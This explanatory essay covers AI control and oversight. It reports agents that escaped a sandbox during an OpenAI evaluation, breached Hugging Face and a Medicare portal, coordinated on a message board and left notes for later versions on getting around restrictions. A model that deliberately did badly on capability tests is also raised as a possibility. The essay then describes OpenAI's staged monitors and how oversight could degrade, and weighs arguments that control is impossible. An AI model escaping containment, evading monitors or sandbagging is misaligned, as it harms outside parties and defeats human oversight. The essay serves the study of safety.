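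### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) separate two ideas that are often confused in laws and company policies. *Control* means acting before or during operation to prevent a failure. *Oversight* includes setting policy, but it is mostly the review of what a system has done, to find failures, repair the damage and give people a reason to prevent further failures. For example, a bank exercises control when it blocks a fraudulent payment, and oversight when it discovers the fraud the next day and reverses the payment.

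Control requires either limits that the designer can state in advance or a person who can judge each action as it happens. A car's fuel injection works too fast for human judgement, but engineers understand it well enough to set its limits beforehand. A language model's changes to a large program are harder to control. A reviewer can watch every change and still not know what it will do, because even the program's developers often don't know. If she has to approve changes whose effects she can't judge, her approval is only a formality.

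Oversight requires the ability to detect failures. Undoing the harm they cause also requires detecting it before it becomes irreversible. A bank can often return stolen money, but nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again, so a review can only help prevent another leak.

Manheim and Homewood conclude that, for some systems, no existing method of supervision is adequate. They ask developers to write down, for each risk, what a safeguard assumes and how it could fail. For example, a driverless car that pulls over and waits for instructions may rely on a passenger to notice the problem. If the owner starts using the car for deliveries without passengers, the safeguard fails even though the car hasn't changed.

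### What OpenAI noticed before and after the attack

OpenAI's July evaluation depended on a similar assumption. It measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws, so OpenAI turned off safeguards it normally uses in its products. OpenAI relied on a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, to contain the models.

OpenAI had evidence well before July that the sandbox was failing. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI traced this alert to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation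 continued.

The breach of Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI system, and OpenAI staff found clues in their own logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The two companies spoke around 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then realised that its own agents were the attackers.

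OpenAI's logs contained evidence of the attack, but about nine days passed between the start of the breach and the discovery of who was responsible. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default, and that evaluations produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the most advanced training runs, which it considered riskiest.

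OpenAI apparently already had a suitable detector, since its technical report on the incident concludes that the guardrails in its commercial products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Running them on the evaluation might have closed the gap in coverage, but it wouldn't necessarily have changed the response to the earlier warnings. Somebody had noticed the internet access 46 days before the breach, and the June alert came two weeks before it. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but an alert that looks decisive afterwards may have looked minor among many others at the time.

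Another incident took longer to come to light. On 18 June, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. It reported the incident to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after learning of it and 84 days after it happened. Better monitoring could shorten only the first delay, because the second depends on how a company responds once it knows.

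Anthropic, too, discovered its models' breaches by reviewing old test runs. Such reviews can reveal how often monitoring has failed, but they come too late to stop the incidents they find.

### How quickly an alarm must lead to action

An alarm can prevent a harm only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until the harm

with all four measured from the start of the dangerous activity or from the end of the step before. A faster detector doesn't help much if the decision takes a week.

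OpenAI has set targets for several of these steps. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving towards checking its most sensitive workloads at least every 30 minutes. It also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. If OpenAI only just met each target, about an hour and a half could pass before anyone ordered a pause.

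That might have been fast enough in July. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes testing the company's new monitors on recorded incidents. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. However, Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that this was the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also knew what had happened in July when it improved the monitors, and a replay can't show whether staff would have acted on the alarm.

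An incident on 20 September gives better evidence because it was new and happened while the monitors were running. A model in training got limited internet access from an environment that should have been isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, but the model had already contacted an outside chatbot. A response within 18 minutes is much faster than one after nine days, but it is still too slow to stop an agent from sending a password, which can take less than a second.

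OpenAI has since shortened the last step with a system called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains how it works:

1. Each research task receives its own identifier.
2. Before a model produces output, the software that runs it asks Control Room whether the task still has permission.
3. If someone has stopped the task, Control Room refuses.

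The software stores each permission for a short time, so a model may keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop. The monitor can also give that order itself, which in Manheim and Homewood's terms makes it part of a control system rather than a tool of oversight.

If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, every request stays blocked until it works again. This rule already applied to research on the most advanced models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also checks for models running outside the system, because Control Room can't stop a model that never sends it a request.

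### What OpenAI now monitors

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal use of Codex, its programming tool. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also monitors all other settings where models at Astra's level can use tools. OpenAI monitors most workloads for less capable models that still exceed GPT-5.5 Thinking. Its August rules require it to monitor evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, which would include the kind of evaluation that went wrong in July.

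A rule based on capability also depends on measuring capability correctly. A model that deliberately did badly on the tests might receive less monitoring than it should.

Monitoring everything with the most thorough method would take a lot of computing power, so OpenAI uses four stages. Probes read a model's activations and pass on anything suspicious. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If it finds a problem, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive workloads, a final automated stage compares the monitored agent's transcript with network records and decides whether to alert a person. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

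The network records are valuable because they don't depend on the agent's account of what it did, just as the acoustic sensor on the relief valve didn't depend on the command.

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. It is still testing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends on a random 5 percent of the traffic that they don't flag. (Internal Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to the language-model reviewer.)

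The random sample is much more likely to include a common failure than a rare one. Suppose the probes never detect a certain behaviour, and each session has an independent 5 percent chance of selection. If the behaviour occurs in 59 sessions, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it occurs in only one session, the chance is 5 percent, and the later stages must still detect the behaviour.

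A real case reaches a person only if every stage passes it on, so each stage adds a chance of missing it. Stages like these make thorough monitoring practical, but they can't catch more than a thorough investigation of every session would.

### Combining isolation, alignment and monitoring

A harmful act has to get past all of a system's independent safeguards, so no single safeguard has to detect or prevent everything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes combining isolation, alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block particular actions.

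The balance between isolation and other safeguards changes as a model moves from research into use. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the training environments for the most advanced models no longer have live internet access, and that several boundaries separate them from other systems. Staff who use a model internally can let it reach more of the internet, their messages and the company's code. Isolation then gives less protection, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, blocking safeguards and live monitoring. When the public uses a model, OpenAI must also guard against deliberate misuse.

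Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox in 1 task in 1,000, the sandbox fails against 1 attempt in 100, and the monitor misses 1 escape in 10. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in 1 task in a million. But an agent skilled enough to escape may also be better at hiding. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, the rate rises to 1 in 200,000.

The failures in July were closely linked. OpenAI had removed other safeguards because it expected the sandbox to hold, so one wrong assumption weakened several layers at once. The November account acknowledges that a sandbox alone can't contain a highly capable model.

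A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, could reveal such shared assumptions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI systems behave unexpectedly at each new level of capability, which makes safety cases harder to write for them than for aviation or nuclear power. The Insider reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification.

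### What outsiders can inspect

A company's account of its safeguards is hard for outsiders to evaluate without access to its systems. OpenAI, for example, can inspect its models' weights, activations and reasoning, as well as its logs and code. Outsiders see what it agrees or is required to show them.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the most extensive outside inspection of OpenAI's monitoring reported so far. It began the day after the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and lasted three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August. Rein and Kaufman, one employed by METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and the other by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable the monitoring. They could read OpenAI's internal code and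 documents and the instructions given to its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

They found several new vulnerabilities and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. Keeping the details private is reasonable because they could help an attacker, but it means the public can't judge how serious the vulnerabilities were. The exercise also covered only the system as it stood on 21 July, so it provides no independent evidence about the improvements OpenAI has made since.

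METR and Redwood also investigated the attack and published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the internet access in May, the alert in June or the search through the logs afterwards. The investigators could study how the agents worked together, but why OpenAI hadn't stopped them earlier was largely outside their remit.

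Access to a model's reasoning can also be restricted. Developers often give outsiders only a summary of the chain of thought, and there are few ways to check a summary without the original. The UK AI Security Institute has complained about restrictions on processing the full reasoning text. Such restrictions make permission to read the text much less useful, because people can't read the reasoning from thousands of runs in a reasonable time, while a monitor could search it all automatically.

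In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The METR and Redwood exercises suggest what to look for in the terms, including which systems and dates the evaluators may examine and what they may publish.

Regulators can require companies to disclose information, but their rules may not cover the system that matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly explains how the company's practices fit Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It describes how OpenAI assesses and reduces risks, which is different from giving a regulator the logs of a particular run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a research model used only inside the company was mainly responsible for the July attack. The Next Web reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not apply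 to such a model.

Manheim and Homewood warn that companies have an incentive to hide failures, or at least not to look for them very hard. Outside review can counter this, but it is less effective when the company chooses the review's dates and scope.

### How oversight could weaken

Full coverage and generous access would still be of limited use if the signals became less informative. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined this danger in *Loss of Oversight*, written for the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They use "oversight" more broadly than Manheim and Homewood do, to include monitoring a model while it runs.

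They identify more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, across five sources of evidence:

| Source of evidence | What makes it useful now | How it could degrade |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Models have limited ability to game tests, and some harmful actions are obvious | Models recognise tests and adjust what they do |
| Chain of thought | Models write much of their reasoning in readable text | Models do more of their reasoning internally |
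| Activations and circuits | People can interpret some internal representations | Training changes the representations, or models develop concepts that people lack |
| Memory | Agents store notes and exchange messages as text | Agents store unreadable lists of numbers, or keep changing their weights during use |
| Honesty training | Models can learn to report what they have done | The honesty doesn't carry over from training to real use |

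The row on memory is relevant to investigations like the one in July. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had earlier found notes in its systems on how to get around internal restrictions, apparently left by an agent for later versions of itself. Staff could read the notes because they were in ordinary language. If the agent had stored the same information as a list of numbers, staff might not have recognised it as instructions.

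Taylor and colleagues' central conclusion is that current oversight is likely to weaken unless developers act, and that newer methods aren't mature enough to replace it. The conclusion rests partly on expert judgement. In Taylor's summary, a degradation rated "likely" has an estimated 55 to 75 percent chance of reaching the stated severity before AI research is fully automated. These estimates are less reliable than measurements, but the sharp rise in Astra's control over its written reasoning, reported a few months later, fits the prediction.

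The outlook for present models was more favourable. Taylor's personal view was that developers could usually catch AIs that deliberately did something bad. Hidden tendencies that a model isn't aware of are much harder to find. July's attack doesn't refute Taylor's view about deliberate behaviour, since the monitors that might have caught the agents weren't running. It fits another of the report's findings, that developers could probably have prevented some past failures with techniques they already had.

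To slow the decline, Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping the most informative signals out of training, so that models don't learn to make them look good. They also want developers to keep logs detailed enough to reproduce an incident, and to state which properties of a model each safety argument depends on, so that an argument doesn't stop being valid without anyone noticing. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* notes that developers don't routinely track many of these properties.

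The experts disagreed about how serious some of the dangers were, including whether models that reason internally will replace those that reason in text, and whether a model's response to a honeypot reveals much about its behaviour elsewhere. They also disagreed about whether monitoring actions, and blocking or reversing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If these measures are enough, a developer can tolerate considerable uncertainty about what a model is thinking. Otherwise, the developer needs stronger evidence before deployment that the model is aligned.

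## The argument that incomplete observability rules out safe control

Developers can close many of the gaps in their oversight by monitoring more of their models' work, responding faster and giving outsiders better access. Remmelt Ellen, who writes on AI safety, and the philosopher Forrest Landry argue that no such improvement would be enough for an AI that keeps learning, makes its own spare parts and no longer needs people. They conclude that such an AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, however carefully its designers had built it.

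### The premises and the definitions

Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, credits Landry with all the technical reasoning. In outline, it runs:

1. Keeping such a system safe requires a feedback loop that detects its effects on the world, models them, simulates where they lead, compares the result with what people need and corrects whatever is harmful.
2. The system's parts interact with each other and with their surroundings in far more ways than any controller inside it can measure or model, so many effects go uncorrected.
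3. Some of these effects help the parts that caused them to last longer or to multiply. Those parts become more common, and so do their effects.
4. Artificial parts need different conditions from human bodies. Making silicon chips, for example, involves temperatures above 1,400 °C.
5. Control therefore eventually fails, and conditions on Earth leave the range in which people can live.

Ellen calls the third and fourth steps together *substrate-needs convergence*, where the substrate is the material the parts are made of. It doesn't require the AI to plan anything. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, suggests that it could happen even to a system that started with the goals its designers wanted, because a system's intentions may not determine all the effects of its operation.

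The conclusion depends on how Ellen and Landry define four terms:

- *Control* of one system by another means that the second can influence the first to reach the states it wants. Ellen takes this from a survey of impossibility theorems, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021).
- *Long term* means forever in theory. In practice, Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, gives it as "over a thousand years", and a later page, *Limits to Control*, as "over hundreds of years".
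- *Safety* means only that the AI leaves conditions within the range that humans need to survive.
- *Fully autonomous AI* means artificial components that keep learning new functions from their environment and maintain themselves without people or other organic life.

The last definition excludes every current model. GPT-6 Astra runs on chips that people manufacture, power and repair, so even a sound version of the argument wouldn't show that OpenAI can't control it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry expects the harm to appear over hundreds of years, not necessarily within a few decades. A lay summary of his work, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, makes the broader claim that any attempt to use artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) will eventually end all carbon-based life.

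### Yampolskiy on monitoring

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he starts from the difficulty of predicting it. In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), he uses "monitorability" in a more demanding sense than OpenAI does. His definition requires an observer to predict accurately which advanced capabilities a system will show for any input, before they appear. He argues that nobody can do this for advanced AI.

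Yampolskiy's reasons for thinking that monitoring is impossible include abilities that nobody trained or tested for, actions too fast for people to follow, learning that continues after release, and a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. These are serious difficulties, but most of them show only that monitoring is incomplete. Some of his reasons are only analogies. He compares AI to a subatomic particle, whose exact position and velocity nobody can know at the same time, and says that an observer has to stop a system from learning in order to assess its state. But a developer can save a copy of the weights and study it while the original keeps learning.

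One of his examples does rest on a proof. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a dishonest developer can plant a *backdoor* in a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Anyone with the secret key can change the classifier's answer by altering the input very slightly. In some versions, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with full access to the code. This limits what inspection can certify, but the proof concerns sabotage during training. It doesn't show that honest training produces anything so well hidden.

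Yampolskiy accepts that partial monitoring can make AI somewhat safer. He recommends complete logs of an AI's thoughts and actions, and AI systems that check each other. He also cites Alexey Turchin's argument that an AI can't hide its thoughts before deciding to hide them, so a monitor might detect the decision. This would work only if the monitor could read the thought containing it.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100 percent safe, and that anything less is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He doesn't extend this to all software, noting that people can verify every line of a simple tic-tac-toe program. According to The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*, he wants developers to build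 narrow tools for specific problems.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Landry bases much of his case on Rice's theorem, and Brcic and Yampolskiy list several limits on AI safety that follow from it. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever sends a certain command. If some programs have the property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

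To see why, suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send a harmful command. Take any program P and write a new program Q that does two things:

1. It runs P with P's outputs disconnected.
2. If P finishes, it sends the harmful command.

Q is harmful exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If one could, a program could apply it to itself and then do the opposite of the result, as the lamp does with predictions about it.

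The theorem is about a checker that must handle every possible program, including those designed to defeat it. A designer has an easier task because she chooses the program. She could send all of Q's output through a filter that deletes the harmful command. The filtered program is safe whether or not P finishes, and she can prove this without knowing what P does.

She could also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", as long as its other answers are always right. She would then reject every program it doesn't approve. By Rice's theorem, some of the programs she rejects will be safe, which makes the checker less useful, but she will never approve an unsafe one.

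Her filter works because she can specify the harmful command exactly. Nobody can write a similar filter for "harm to people", because whether an output harms anyone depends on the world outside the program. This is a major obstacle to verifying AI, but it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. The theorem also doesn't explain why it is hard to test a fixed language model whose prompts and answers have a maximum length. A procedure could in principle try them all, but there are far too many to do so in practice.

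On the show, Landry nevertheless argued from the theorem that in the general case nobody can establish that an AI will be even 10 percent aligned for ten minutes. He listed five requirements for safety: knowing the inputs, modelling the system, predicting its outputs, judging whether they are safe, and blocking those that aren't. In his view, developers can't meet any of the five well enough.

Jim Rutt, host of The Jim Rutt Show, objected that engineers can't guarantee a bridge's safety either, but they can reduce the risk until it is safe enough to use. Landry replied that engineers have equations that predict how a bridge will respond to wind or heavy traffic, whereas for AI there is no approximation to improve on. Rutt then suggested sending a language model a million test prompts and studying the answers statistically.

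Rice's theorem doesn't support Landry's reply. It rules out a checker that is always right about every program, but not a good estimate of how one program behaves over a known range of inputs. If a million independent, representative sessions contain no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million. Landry made a better point when he said that an AI's outputs can become its later inputs, as when articles about one model end up in the training data of the next. The test sessions may then no longer be representative. How much this matters depends on how fast the system changes, which is an empirical question.

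Another proof on Brcic and Yampolskiy's list shows why such results need careful reading. Yampolskiy used a paradox of self-reference, such as the order "disobey this order", to prove that no one can perfectly control an AI that takes every order literally. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof applies to controlling any sufficiently complex agent, including a person, and even to self-control. The proof therefore doesn't identify a danger specific to AI.

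### How much a controller can leave unmeasured

Ellen's argument relies less on computability than on the number of things a controller would have to track. His first premise, that safety requires feedback, is reasonable for the AI he describes, since a system that mines, manufactures and rebuilds itself across the planet would hardly be safe without some feedback. But the premise isn't always true. A computer with no network connection can't send data over a network, even if nothing keeps correcting it.

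One critic answered that an AI with the right goals would notice that it was making the world unsafe and change course or shut itself down. Ellen replied that this assumes the AI can track its effects. He is right that having good goals doesn't give an AI the measurements it needs, although it would give the AI a reason to look for them.

The second premise, that no controller can measure everything, is true if it is only a claim about how much a controller can measure. The law of requisite variety and the limits on self-measurement both support it. But a controller doesn't need to measure everything. The thermostat, for example, needed no information about the weather.

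Feedback can also work when the causes of an error are unknown, as long as the controller can measure the error itself. Suppose new disturbances push some quantity up to 1 unit further from its target at each step, and the controller removes a tenth of the existing deviation. If e is the size of the deviation, then

e(t+1) ≤ 0.9·e(t) + 1

A deviation that starts below 10 units never exceeds 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. If people are safe up to 20 units, they stay safe even though the controller never identifies the source of the disturbances or removes the whole error.

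Defenders of the argument answer that nobody can list the relevant quantities in advance. The history of CFCs partly supports this. Chemists chose them as refrigerants around 1930 partly because they were neither very poisonous nor flammable, and scientists didn't warn until 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer. But governments still agreed in 1987 to cut production, so a variable missing from the first list can be discovered and acted on later.

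The defenders add that a learning system keeps changing, so a complete list may not stay complete. Ellen illustrates this with a computer server. Redundant copies can correct a flipped bit, and checksums can detect a damaged message, but neither reveals that a correctly transmitted program is malicious. Virus scanners look for malicious programs, but they don't detect a harmful behaviour hidden in a neural network running on the same machine. Each new layer brings new kinds of error that reliable lower layers don't prevent.

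The example shows that a fixed set of checks is inadequate, but not that new checks must always come too late. To show that, Ellen and Landry would need something like the proof about the falling rod, where the dangerous motion grows by itself and the only sensor can't detect it. Their second premise establishes only that something goes unmeasured, so they would still have to show that every self-sufficient AI has such a motion and that no additional sensor could reveal it in time.

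### Whether uncorrected effects build up

The third premise is meant to fill this gap. If selection favours whatever escapes correction, it will produce hidden harmful effects even if none were hidden at the start.

Suppose one component in a million carries a variation that gives it 1 percent more copies per generation than the others. Without correction, components with the variation would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations. If inspections removed just 2 percent of those components in each generation, they would become rarer instead, because 1.01 × 0.98 is less than 1. Inspections can therefore miss 98 percent of them and still keep the variation from spreading, but not if they can't detect it at all.

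Ellen argues that inspection makes this outcome more likely, since it removes the variants it can detect and leaves room for the rest. The same concern motivates the advice not to train models against the signals used to monitor them. Still, a variant that escapes one inspection may not escape a different one, and it needs some advantage in copying as well as the ability to hide. A designer might also be able to restrict which components can copy themselves.

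Another critic pointed out that semiconductor factories are full of automated systems, yet their failures don't accumulate until everyone there is dead, because people and machines notice and correct errors. Ellen replied that factories depend on living workers. If a factory harms too many of them, the others leave and it has to close, so factories must remain tolerable to humans even where nobody has measured the danger. A fully self-sufficient AI would lack this safeguard, which is a good reason to be wary of such a system and perhaps to keep AI dependent on people. But it doesn't follow that all the other safeguards would fail.

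A difference in needs isn't enough to establish the fourth premise either. A furnace at 1,400 °C can operate safely in a town where people live at 20 °C, because the heat stays inside. People are in danger only if the conditions the machines need spread until too little of the Earth remains habitable. One reader asked why this had to happen when machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that the reader was assuming deliberate planning, whereas his argument is about unplanned selection. That reply addresses the machines' motives, but it doesn't establish that selection would spread those conditions so far.

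### Requests for a formal version

The same reader concluded that the argument described a plausible scenario and was not "an absolute syllogistic argument". In another exchange, a critic said anyone could construct toy worlds in which a controller succeeds, and asked why control was impossible for any mind in the real world. Ellen answered that control reaches only a small part of a system's effects, whereas selection acts on all of them. A third person who read the exchange thought Ellen had asserted this more than proved it.

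Another commenter asked for a short, fully specified argument with a simple set-up, preferably in mathematical form. Ellen replied that a simple model wouldn't be fully specified, and that a fully specified one would be so long that most readers would give up. The commenter later accepted that the request had been unreasonable, but thought that even an incomplete toy model would be a big step forward.

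That seems right. A toy model doesn't have to include everything in the world. Someone could specify how components copy themselves, what a controller can measure and how quickly it can add new sensors, and then work out whether harmful variants always win. Critics could then dispute particular assumptions, whereas at present they have to judge the whole argument at once, in unfamiliar terms. Landry's underlying philosophy takes up a 517-page book, and one critic complained that it used words such as "proof" and "theorem" in nonstandard ways. Ellen said that he and his collaborators had since stopped calling their argument a proof and now called it "formal reasoning".

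Landry has worked with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model of all the sequences of outputs that an AI could produce. They use it to examine how many of these sequences would be lethal to humans, how thoroughly the lethal ones are mixed with the harmless ones, and whether a controller simpler than the AI could tell them apart. The model borrows from cryptography the idea of a *hash function*, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that a tiny change alters the whole output. If lethal and harmless sequences were mixed this thoroughly, no simple controller could separate them. Much of the argument therefore depends on showing that real AI systems behave like this, since engineers generally try to build machines in which similar actions have similar results.

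Sandberg, Landry and Yampolskiy were among the researchers invited to a workshop on the limits of control at the University of Louisville from 11 to 13 June 2025. The programme included a session on toy models and a talk by Sandberg on whether we can learn anything useful about AI from the known theoretical limits. *Limits to Control*, the field's page on the forum LessWrong, lists three posts by Ellen and Petillo from the following two months but no mathematical paper from the workshop. The public argument is therefore still made mainly in essays and discussions.

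### Three conclusions of different strength

Ellen separates two claims. One is that nobody can soundly guarantee that the risk of human extinction from such an AI will stay below a chosen limit. The other is that extinction becomes certain over time. A risk can be low even if nobody can prove that it is, so the first claim could be true and the second false. Yampolskiy's demand for perfect safety raises a third issue, which is how much risk is acceptable. The premises support three possible conclusions to different degrees:

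| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No absolute guarantee of safety | Premises 1 and 2, and the possibility that an unmeasured effect is dangerous |
| No guarantee over unlimited time | The same, and a risk that doesn't fall fast enough as time passes |
| No acceptable level of risk | Premises 3 and 4 with harm that is likely or fast enough to matter, or a standard of proof that developers can't meet |

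The first conclusion is well supported. Brcic and Yampolskiy reach it partly because nobody completely knows the basic laws of the physical world in which any AI exists, so a proof about its program can't cover everything that might happen. But proofs about the designs of bridges and aircraft have the same limit.

The second needs an assumption about how the risk changes. If an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, independently of other years, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, but the chance over a thousand years is only about 0.1 percent. So a catastrophe that is certain eventually may still be unlikely within the hundreds of years that Ellen and Landry use in practice. If the risk falls over time, a catastrophe may never happen. For instance, a risk of 1 percent in the first century that halved in every later century would add up to less than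 2 percent over all time. Premise 3 would rule this out if it showed that selection keeps the risk from falling, but nobody has shown that selection must do this.

One of the two ways to argue for the third conclusion is to show that the danger is large and close enough to matter. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among the components of such an AI would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. He gives reasons why it could be fast, such as how quickly machines can copy code, but doesn't calculate the rate.

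The other way is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Ellen appeals to the precautionary principle and argues that people should never build such an AI if they can't show that the risk is below a reasonable limit. This argument doesn't depend on premises 3 and 4, and it is persuasive as long as developers have no good estimate of the risk. But a better estimate could change the answer, and again, nobody has proved that producing one is impossible.

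Yampolskiy's standard is stricter, because he considers anything short of complete safety insufficient. Even a small risk might be too much, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million deaths on average. But no technology has zero risk, so requiring it would forbid everything that could conceivably lead to extinction. In their survey, Yampolskiy and Brcic accept that developers can obtain probabilistic guarantees, but leave open how strong a guarantee would be enough.
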